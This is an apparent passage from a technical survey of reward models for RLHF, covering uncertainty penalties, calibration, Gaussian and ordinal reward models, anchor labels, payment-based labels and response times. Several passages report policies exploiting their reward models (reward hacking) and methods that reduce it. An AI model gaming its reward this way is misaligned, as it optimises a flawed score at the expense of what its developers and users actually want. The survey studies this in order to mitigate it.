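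With $\alpha = 1$, a topic feature of 3 adds 9 to the variance of every response to that prompt. A penalty on the variance then lowers all their rewards equally, without changing which response is best. A penalty on the standard deviation, however, separates the responses much less. If the other features add 1 to the variance of one response and nothing to another's, the standard deviations are 3.16 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.16. Using the variance of the difference from a reference response, $(z - z_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top H^{-1} (z - z_{\mathrm{ref}})$, removes the topic feature and avoids both effects.

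Yang and colleagues tested their method in much the same way as Coste and colleagues, with the same kind of artificial judge and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The judge's scores for the responses picked by a single reward model eventually fell as the number of responses grew, and the uncertainty penalty reduced this decline. An ordinary ensemble did much better than a single model, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved it further. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better.

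More recent work treats other parts of the model as uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the representation of a response and the last layer's weights as random. Non-negative rewards still have no fixed zero, because adding a positive constant to all of them keeps them non-negative. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples supplied when the model is used, so a user can change which preferences the model applies without retraining it.

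*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a response's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, a measure that accounts for how widely the data vary in each direction. In a linear model, the variance formula above is almost a distance of this kind, so we would expect a high correlation even if the variance were a poor guide to where the model was wrong. The paper's results from policy training are more useful. Training a policy on the reward inferred in the first of five rounds led to exploitation, while the rewards from later rounds, when the posterior was narrower, reduced toxic output about as much as a reference method did.

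### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, a LoRA ensemble, dropout, and the Bayesian linear layer. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and training used three preference datasets. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting network affected the results most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model.

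*RewardUQ* also uses the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, which it calls crucial and often overlooked. Its measure of confidence depends on centring. The measure puts an interval around each response's average score and counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose three members score one answer at 2, 5 and 9, and another at 1, 4 and 8. With intervals of one standard deviation either side, the probability that people choose the first answer could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.97%, although every member's scores give 73%. After exact centring, every member scores the answers at 0.5 and −0.5, and both ends of the range are 73%.

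Disagreement within an ensemble can also represent disagreement between people. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Halpern and colleagues (2025), who train ensembles to match how annotators' opinions divide. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, the ensemble should predict 70%. If its prediction is the share of members that score that answer higher, the members' scores need no common zero or unit, because the share depends only on how each member ranks the answers. But a developer who penalised this kind of disagreement would penalise controversial answers instead of uncertain ones.

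### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* corrects a reward model's unit after training. The developer replaces the predicted choice probability with

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))/T}}$$

and picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest loss on comparisons held out from training. Suppose the model puts one response 3 points above the other in every held-out pair, which implies a 95% chance that people will choose it, but they choose it only 73% of the time. The best temperature is then about 3, which reduces each gap to 1 and the prediction to 73%. The ranking stays the same.

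This sets the unit relative to the noise in the held-out comparisons. More consistent annotators would give a lower temperature and larger rewards. A developer can also fit a separate temperature for each member of an ensemble, using the same comparisons. This gives the members a common unit and, unlike standardisation, reduces the influence of a member whose confident predictions are often wrong. It does not give them a common zero, because shifts cancel in the formula.

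One temperature can correct a model's average confidence, but it can't distinguish familiar responses from unfamiliar ones. Suppose the model also predicts gaps of 3 between responses unlike any in its training data, where its ranking is no better than chance. With a temperature of 3, it still predicts 73% when the right figure is 50%. If half the held-out pairs were unfamiliar, the best temperature would make every prediction about 62%. The average would be right, but the model would be underconfident about familiar pairs and overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Lowering confidence only for the unfamiliar pairs requires a measure of uncertainty that is higher for them.

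Gleave and Irving's ensemble gave choice probabilities that were well calibrated on average, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to where it was wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also reports well-calibrated scores, but reports that they can be trusted only for responses that resemble the training data and score within the tested range. Reinforcement learning tends to move a policy's responses outside both limits.

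*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that adding label noise to UltraFeedback reduced a reward model's calibration error on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons. Conflicting labels keep the gaps between scores smaller, so the noise may have acted as crude temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature would shrink the gaps without corrupting the training data.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

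Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2's public leaderboard, except for two models whose scores came from a different training method. Each test item has a prompt and four responses, one of them correct. They left out one category in which several responses can be correct, leaving questions about factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

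They turned each model's four scores into probabilities that each response was the best. They then pooled these probabilities across all prompts and positions and calculated the expected calibration error using ten equal-width bins.

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Among the benchmark's scores, the overall leaderboard score correlated most strongly with calibration, though the two rankings did not match exactly. By category, the correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness in the first two categories is more a matter of degree, while a small mistake in mathematics can make the whole answer wrong.

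A reward model's calibration error can fall as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence scores are no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% for three models with accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91% on the original RewardBench. A model that always gave 95% confidence would have errors of about 25%, 14% and 4% at those accuracies. The reported improvement is therefore not evidence that the more accurate models' confidence scores are better at identifying doubtful answers.

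The unit may also affect the results on RewardBench 2. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options, response $i$ is the best with probability $e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$. A footnote by Thies and colleagues suggests that they used this formula, but the formula in their appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores, $r_i / \sum_j r_j$. The table shows the probability for the first of four responses with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1.

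| Scores | With exponentials | With raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 added to each | 71% | 28% |
| Each doubled | 95% | 50% |

Calculating probabilities from raw scores would make the result depend on the arbitrary zero, and negative scores could produce impossible probabilities. Using exponentials of the scores avoids both problems, but the result still depends on the unit. Thies and colleagues describe no step that rescales the models first, so a model might do badly only because its unit is wrong. Fitting one temperature per model on separate items would show how much of the difference between models is due to their units.

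The best temperature for this benchmark may not be the best for predicting human choices. Suppose a model always scores the correct response 1 point above the other three, because annotators would choose it over each of them 73% of the time. The model is right on every item and matches the annotators' choice rates exactly, but it gives the correct response a probability of only 48%. Its calibration error would be 0.26. Lowering the temperature would reduce that error but make the model overestimate how often annotators choose the correct response.

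## Reward models that learn a variance, and the two labels that fix it

An ensemble's members usually agree more as they are trained on more data, but people may keep disagreeing about two responses however many of them compare the pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. A *Gaussian reward model* is meant to represent such disagreement by giving each response a mean and a standard deviation.

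### Disagreement in a single score

A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving two scores closer together. If 60% of annotators choose A over B, the fitted gap is 0.41. That gap could come from two answers that people can hardly tell apart, or from two very different answers, one of which some people love and others hate.

In a Gaussian reward model, the utility of response $a$ to a randomly chosen annotator is normal with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. If the utilities of two responses are independent, the choice probability is

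$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

This is the Thurstone model with a separate amount of noise for each answer. It can fit choices that no single set of scores can. For example, if a divisive answer A has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, and answers B and C have means 0 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, people choose A over B 63% of the time and B over C 92% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. If each answer had only a score and every pair used the same link, A would have to beat C more often than B does, because people choose A over B more than half the time.

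In practice, a Bradley–Terry model may not even shrink the gap for divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained some of these models on majority votes and others on every annotator's vote. Both kinds produced gaps about as large for new divisive pairs as for pairs on which annotators agreed. Identifying divisive pairs by the size of the gap worked slightly worse than guessing.

### One constant for all means and deviations

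Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons cannot fix the unit of a Gaussian reward model. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant $c$:

$$\frac{c\mu_a - c\mu_b}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_a^2 + c^2\sigma_b^2}} = \frac{c(\mu_a - \mu_b)}{c\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}} = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}.$$

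In the Gaussian model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves every choice probability unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish the original values from the rescaled ones. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the Bradley–Terry model, where the noise has a fixed size, only this shift does so. Doubling a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.99 raises the predicted choice rate from 73% to 88%, but in the Gaussian model, doubling the standard deviations along with the gap keeps the rate at 73%.

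When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant $c$ and its own shift. So a standard deviation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is not evidence that people disagree more about responses to the first prompt.

With few responses per prompt, the choice frequencies leave more than shift and scale undetermined, which the proposition does not rule out. Suppose a prompt has two responses and 73% of annotators choose the first. A gap of 1 fits if both standard deviations are 1.15, but also if one is 0.5 and the other 1.55, in either order. So even with the gap fixed, we cannot tell from the vote which response is more divisive. Three responses provide three choice frequencies, but four unknowns remain after we set the zero and the unit. It takes four responses to have as many frequencies as unknowns, six of each. Most datasets have fewer responses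 per prompt, so the network has to infer the deviations from similar text elsewhere.

### Earlier mean-and-variance models

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a Gaussian reward model by minimising the negative log of the choice probability above. They did not fix the scale, but used the output in two ways that a common rescaling cannot affect.

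They first computed the share of all variation in utility that the responses' means account for:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathrm{average}(\sigma^2)}.$$

Multiplying all means and deviations by $c$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $c^2$, so the ratio does not change. The data combined comparisons of how helpful responses were with comparisons of how harmless they were, without telling the model which was which. The ratio was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together, as we would expect if mixing two criteria creates disagreement. However, comparisons do not fix a zero for each prompt, and the arbitrary constants this leaves add to the variance of the means and raise the ratio.

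They also ranked responses by a low quantile of utility instead of the mean. The 1% quantile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. A common rescaling multiplies it by $c$ for every response, so the ranking stays the same. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Their model did so 30.5% of the time by the mean and 20.3% by the 1% quantile. Using the quantile instead of the mean lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.4% to 66.4%.

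However, a learned variance does not recover how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants that mentions a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 units, but 80% vote against the information. If the 20% gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4 and the votes would be identical. In both cases, a Gaussian model gives the higher mean to the response that wins most votes, because it gives a response more than a 50% chance of being chosen only when its mean is higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, when unrecorded differences between people affect their choices, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

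Zhang and colleagues fixed the unit of utility by setting numerical cut-offs for their annotators' labels, which were tie, slight preference and significant preference. The model treats a difference in utility of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. If the difference has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the probability of a tie is 24%. Doubling the mean and standard deviation lowers it to 12%, so the probability of each label now depends on the scale. The zero point remains arbitrary, because the cut-offs apply only to differences.

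On the two datasets, this model chose the annotators' preferred response 66% and 68% of the time, compared with 53% and 57% for a Gaussian model trained with the simpler loss. It ranked a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than an undisputed one 62% and 58% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for the Gaussian model. The new model also used more detailed labels and allowed the two responses' utilities to be correlated, so fixing the unit may not be the reason for the improvement.

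### Two standards

Fang and colleagues fix both the zero and the unit by adding *anchor labels*. Each label records whether a response's utility reaches a fixed standard. There are two standards, a low one at $\tau_1$ and a high one at $\tau_2$. The probability that the response reaches standard $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ be the point below which a share $q_k$ of the standard normal distribution lies. Then

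$$\mu - \tau_1 = \sigma z_1, \qquad \mu - \tau_2 = \sigma z_2.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the mean and leaves $\tau_2 - \tau_1 = \sigma(z_1 - z_2)$, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

The division is always possible because more of the distribution lies above the low standard than above the high one. The table shows the calculation for three responses, with standards at −1 and 1.

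| Share reaching −1 | Share reaching 1 | $z_1$ and $z_2$ | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 69% | 31% | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 98% | 50% | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

If annotators compared the first two responses, they would split evenly, and no one could tell from the vote that opinions of the second response vary twice as much.

A single standard would fix the zero but not the unit, because multiplying $\mu - \tau_1$ and $\sigma$ by the same constant for every response changes neither $q_1$ nor any choice probability. The second standard rules out this rescaling because its distance from the first is fixed.

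That distance is the unit, so if the researcher called the same two standards −10 and 10, the three deviations would be 10, 20 and 10, with no change in anyone's judgement. The labels therefore measure utility only relative to the standards. They still allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, provided that annotators apply the same standards to every prompt, but "good enough" may mean something different for a poem than for advice about a stain.

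The derivation also assumes a normal distribution. Some mean and standard deviation will always fit two probabilities, so testing that assumption requires a third standard. The model implies that only 0.1% of people would place the first response in the table above a standard at 3. If 10% did, the distribution would not be normal.

The proof uses no comparisons at all. Fang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error in the fitted means and deviations. The part that comes from limited data is roughly proportional to

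$$\frac{1}{w}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n_{\text{pref}}}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n_{\text{anc}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{pref}}$ and $n_{\text{anc}}$ are the numbers of comparisons and anchor-labelled responses, $K$ measures the flexibility of the fitted functions, and $w$ is the weight on the anchor labels during training. Comparisons enter this bound only as a source of sampling error, and the anchor labels do all the work of identifying the two functions. Comparisons may still improve the estimates in practice, since the bound is only an upper limit.

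### Training on both kinds of label

The network in Fang and colleagues' method is a language model with two output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance. Let $v$ be the share of annotators who chose the first response in a pair, and $P$ the model's probability for that choice. An anchor-labelled response falls below both standards, between them or above both, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. The loss is

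$$-\big[v \log P + (1 - v)\log(1 - P)\big] - w \log \pi,$$

with each part averaged over its own dataset. A response with mean 0 and deviation 1 has a 68% chance of falling between standards at −1 and 1, so that outcome costs 0.38 and either of the others costs 1.84. With a deviation of 2 the costs are 0.96 and 1.18. Labels that cluster in the middle therefore favour a small deviation, and labels at both extremes favour a large one.

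Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 10,000 training examples and true deviations between 0.01 and 3. They drew each response's anchor labels from the same utility distribution that generated the votes, as the proof assumes. Over 20 runs, the two-anchor model predicted choices better than a Bradley–Terry model and a plain Gaussian model, and its means and deviations correlated better with the true ones than the plain Gaussian model's did. It still outperformed the plain Gaussian model when up to 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

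The anchors may have produced these gains by setting a separate zero and unit for each prompt, or simply by providing more information about the responses. Fixing a single unit shared by all prompts cannot explain the gains, because a common rescaling changes no choice probability and so cannot affect accuracy or any other score based on predicted choices. It doesn't change correlations either.

### Results on four datasets

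The main experiments used four datasets, each with several votes per pair and between 8,000 and 40,000 comparisons: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM came from ten reward models instead of people. Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with a tied vote, which removed some of the clearest evidence of disagreement.

None of the datasets came with the anchor labels the method needs, so the labels were made from scores for each response. The scores came from an existing Skywork reward model or from one of two language-model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judges rated six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, from 1 to 10. The standards were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, and the anchor loss had a weight of 0.1.

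The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Both the Bradley–Terry and the Gaussian models in the table were trained on vote shares.

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Plain Gaussian | Skywork anchors | Pro anchors | Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
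| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

The gains are large on MultiPref and mostly small elsewhere. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes was a stronger baseline in some cases, reaching 58.6% on MultiPref with 1 billion parameters. At the larger model size, Skywork anchors improved the Brier score on MultiPref from 0.178 for the plain Gaussian model to 0.151 (lower is better). On HelpSteer2 at that size, two of the three anchor versions had worse Brier scores than the plain Gaussian model.

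On a second benchmark, which tests predictions of human preferences, no anchor version of these models beat Bradley–Terry by more than 1.4 percentage points, and a few did slightly worse.

The anchor labels also gave the new models information that the baselines did not have. Skywork's model is 93.1% accurate on RewardBench. Among the models in the table trained on its labels, only the larger ones trained on HelpSteer2 come within about five points, and the rest are far below. Learning from a better reward model could explain much of the improvement, but it does not explain all of it, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with Flash anchors scored 83.1%, slightly higher than the model that supplied its labels (81.7%). A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same extra scores would have been a useful control.

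### Whose variance the labels measure

The proof assumes that anchor labels and comparisons come from the same varying utilities, but a judge's score for a response does not vary from person to person. Fang and colleagues set the DeepSeek judges to give their most likely output, and a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so each response is always above a standard or always below it. Any spread the network learns from these labels reflects its uncertainty in predicting the score. Only the comparisons contain information about disagreement among annotators.

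The labels are also in their source's units, because the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is measured in Skywork points or judge points. A deviation of 2 in one version of the model therefore may not equal a deviation of 2 in another. If the source is a reward model trained on comparisons within prompts, its scores have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, which carries over to the anchor labels.

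Fang and colleagues also cite a change in the correlation between means and deviations as evidence that the anchors separate quality from disagreement. The correlation was strong in the plain Gaussian model and weaker with anchors. But the true correlation is unknown, so a weaker one is not necessarily more accurate. A direct test would be to have a panel of people judge each response against both standards, then compare the learned deviations with the spread of their judgements.

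### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Fang and colleagues next used reward models trained on MultiPref to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. They scored the selected responses with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. All three anchor versions beat the baselines, and the Skywork version did best. Ranking by a lower quantile of utility improved the results further.

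This is evidence that the learned deviations are useful, but not that the unit matters, because rescaling everything by the same factor doesn't change any ranking by quantile.

The unit of reward does matter in reinforcement learning, because training weighs the reward against a divergence penalty. Fang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 prompts with a penalty coefficient of 0.02. The policies trained on the plain Gaussian model and on the Bradley–Terry model of majority votes soon learned to exploit their rewards, and their scores from the judge fell. The policies trained with anchors kept their high scores. Better information in the anchor labels could explain this result, but so could a difference in the size of the rewards, which would change the penalty's relative strength. Repeating the test with all rewards scaled to the same spread would help separate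 the two explanations.

### Ratings from 1 to 9

A reward model can also predict a whole distribution of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the distribution of a response's rating. If $p_a(i)$ is the probability that response $a$ has rating $i$, the probability that it beats response $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_a(i) \sum_{j < i} p_b(j).$$

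Unlike a normal distribution, this distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent a response that some people rate 2 and others rate 8.

The formula uses only the order of the ratings, so comparisons alone cannot determine the distances between them. These distances matter because the final reward is the average rating. A response that always gets 5 has a higher average than one that gets 1 or 8 with equal probability, whose average is 4.5. If we square the ratings, the averages become 25 and 32.5 and the order reverses, although each response still beats the other half the time. Comparisons alone also cannot determine the overall level of the ratings, since ratings of 2 and 3 for two responses fit a comparison as well as 7 and 8 do.

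The method fixes the level by adding labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which training ties to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels for general prompts, and people corrected the labels for mathematics and code where they could check the answer. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell on RewardBench at all four model sizes.

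Unlike Fang and colleagues' experiments, this work includes baselines that use the same labels. At 32 billion parameters, the ordinal model averaged 73.9% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 70.6% for a classifier that predicted the three levels and averaged them. Without the labels, the ordinal model averaged 74.2%, so at this size the labels did not improve its ranking overall.

Labels from people worked better. Six experts labelled role-playing dialogues, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. Adding these labels raised the overall score on a role-playing test from 64.3 to 65.4, or from 68.1 to 70.2 when training also included general comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model that used the labels to weight its comparisons scored 64.2 without the general comparisons and 67.9 with them.

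Moving the boundaries hardly affected accuracy. When ratings from 0 to 9 were divided into 0–3, 4–5 and 6–9, average accuracy was 73.8%. The position of a boundary changes what a rating of 6 means, but a benchmark of comparisons does not test that.

### User satisfaction as an absolute label

Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained a reward model without comparisons. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models, and had a language model classify each follow-up message by how satisfied the user seemed with the previous response. After they removed unclear cases, 186,000 responses remained, with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

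The model uses *ordinal regression*, which predicts the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each of the three boundaries between levels. The reward is

$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The reward gives each boundary the same weight, which treats the levels as equally far apart, although the training loss does not require this.

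Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.76% on pairs from RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. To turn the gap between two scores into a confidence, they used *Platt scaling*:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \times \text{gap} + b)}}.$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs and measured the error on the other half. Like temperature scaling, this step sets the unit after training, so the low error does not show that the original rewards had the right unit. It does show that larger gaps go with more reliable choices. Accuracy was below 80% over all pairs, but 87% over the roughly half with a gap above 0.2.

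A second test is more relevant to the missing zero. Peng and colleagues collected 948 responses to different prompts, each labelled positive or negative, and measured how often a positive response scored higher than a negative one. WildReward did considerably better than reward models trained on comparisons, as we would expect if absolute labels give the scores a common zero across prompts. The test favours WildReward, though, because it came from the same collection as WildReward's training data and used the same kind of label. It also doesn't measure the unit, since applying any increasing transformation to all the scores would give the same result.

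The meaning of the zero depends on what users count as satisfactory. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels. The corrections raised the share of sensitive prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the refusal higher from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they also lowered the share of harmless prompts on which it ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97% to 72%.

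## Preference strength, response times and graded margins

A satisfaction label rates one response by itself. Other methods keep the comparison and record more about it, such as how much the annotator would pay for the better answer, how long she took to choose, or whether her preference was slight or clear. These records can add information to the choice, but using them requires assumptions about people's willingness to pay, response times and grading.

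### Choosing between whole models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. In their example, a developer has to choose between two language models. Model 1 avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, and model 2 has slightly better spelling and style on two other questions. Model 2 wins two of the three comparisons, but if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, model 1 is far better.

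No algorithm can always pick the better model if it only knows which of two answers to the same prompt a developer prefers. Suppose two developers rank the answers to every prompt in the same order, but one cares more about a medical prompt and the other about a style prompt. Their comparisons produce identical datasets, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, even when a different model is better for each.

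The proof assumes that the better answer always wins, so it does not cover noisy choices. When choices are noisy, the frequency with which each answer wins can identify the reward gaps if the link function is known. Whitfill and Slocum do not rely on these frequencies, because real datasets rarely repeat a comparison and because correcting a typo can win as often as correcting dangerous medical advice.

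They also work out how much of the reward the developer needs to know. If the developer ranks models by their average reward over prompts, two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ rank all models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x, y) = a\,r_2(x, y) + b(x),$$

where $a$ is one positive constant for all prompts and $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. A missing zero for each prompt is therefore harmless here, but a separate unknown unit for each prompt is not. To trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, the developer needs both in the same unit.

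### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. If $w$ is the stated payment, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}) - w\big)^2.$$

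Doubling every reward now changes the loss, because the payments set the size of each gap. Each prompt still has an arbitrary zero.

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge the models as a whole. The same labeler also compared the responses to each prompt and stated payments. A version of DPO trained on the payments favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for the payment-trained version and 33% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that payments contain useful information about preference strength beyond the choice, but it doesn't show that developers can combine payments from different people.

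With simulated labels that gave the exact reward gap, training on gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO. The gains were smaller with the real payments. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When larger payments counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, although this measure uses the same kind of label as the training. The model trained on payments also won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 on a public benchmark, up from 3.8%.

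Whitfill and Slocum's evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. They found that the payments were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution, and took this as a violation of the model. But the model assumes that the noise in a single comparison is logistic, not that the gaps across a dataset are. They also found that rewards learned from payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than rewards learned from choices. Part of that difference could come from units, because the choices contain no information about how large a payment should be. Fitting one multiplier to the rewards learned from choices before measuring their error would make the comparison fairer.

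Money is also an imperfect unit, because the labelers only stated what they would pay and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them. Whitfill and Slocum then divide each labeler's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, arguing that rescaling a reward changes nothing. That is true when all rewards are multiplied by the same constant, but this step uses a different constant for each labeler. If one labeler saw mostly medical questions and offered around $50, while another saw mostly spelling errors and offered around 50 cents, the division would give their gaps equal weight. The division is safe only if the labelers see similar pairs and care about them to a similar degree.

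### What response times can identify

Response times can be recorded without asking people an extra question. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer argued in 2021 that the distribution of response times can reveal which of two options a person prefers, with weaker assumptions about noise than choices alone require.

We can't infer which option someone values more from choices alone without an assumption about the noise in their judgments. Suppose Ana picks A over B 60% of the time. When she picks A, it seems better by 1, and when she picks B, it seems better by 2. If the noise averages zero, A's true advantage is the average of its perceived advantage, $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, so B is slightly better even though she usually picks A. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, but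 we can't tell from the choices whether the noise is symmetric.

Now suppose Ana decides faster when she perceives a larger gap, and equally fast whichever answer the gap favours. In this example, her choices of B would all be faster than her choices of A. More generally, let $G$ be the gap she perceives, positive when A seems better. The average of $G$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(G > z) - P(G < -z)\big]\,dz.$$

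Each value of $z$ corresponds to a deadline, because gaps larger than $z$ produce choices before a certain time. $P(G > z)$ is the share of all trials in which Ana has picked A by that deadline, and $P(G < -z)$ is the share in which she has picked B. If A is ahead at every deadline, the integral cannot be negative, so A is at least as good as B, even if the noise is lopsided. In the example above, B is ahead at the early deadlines, so the response times give no support to A.

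The argument requires noise that averages to zero, response times that always fall as the perceived gap between the answers grows, and enough repeated comparisons to measure the distribution of those times. A bias towards the first answer on the screen would violate the first condition by shifting the average noise away from zero.

If the noise is also symmetric, the times can rank the gaps of different pairs. Ana then perceives a gap larger than the true one half the time, so the time by which half of all trials have ended in a choice of A is the time she takes when she perceives the true gap. Suppose half her trials have ended in a choice of A after 3 seconds when she compares A with C, and in a choice of B after 5 seconds when she compares B with C. Then A is further above C than B is, and she should prefer A to B although she has never compared them. This works even if the noise is larger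 for one pair than for the other, which would make comparing choice frequencies misleading. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, the times can also help predict how often she would pick A over B.

Response times do not determine the unit of utility. Suppose we double all utilities and the noise, and assume that Ana takes as long over a gap of 2 as we previously assumed she took over a gap of 1. The model then predicts the same choices and the same response times as before.

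The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology explains why strong preferences should produce fast choices. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total for one option reaches a threshold. The average rate of accumulation, $v$, is proportional to the gap in utility. If $a$ is the threshold and the noise has unit variance per second, then

$$\text{log odds of the better option} = 2va, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va).$$

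Choice probabilities depend only on the product $va$, but response times let us separate the two factors. Suppose Ana picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C equally often, but takes 4 seconds on average to decide between A and B and 1 second between B and C. The rates $v$ are then 0.24 and 0.48, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, and she decided between B and C on half as much evidence. If we had used only her choice frequencies and assumed the same link function for all pairs, we would have inferred equal gaps.

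Response times are also informative when choices are unanimous. With a threshold of 2, a rate of 2 gives 99.97% agreement and an average response time of 1 second, while a rate of 4 gives nearly perfect agreement and an average of half a second. A hundred response times could distinguish these cases even though a hundred choices could not.

### Training on the order of strengths

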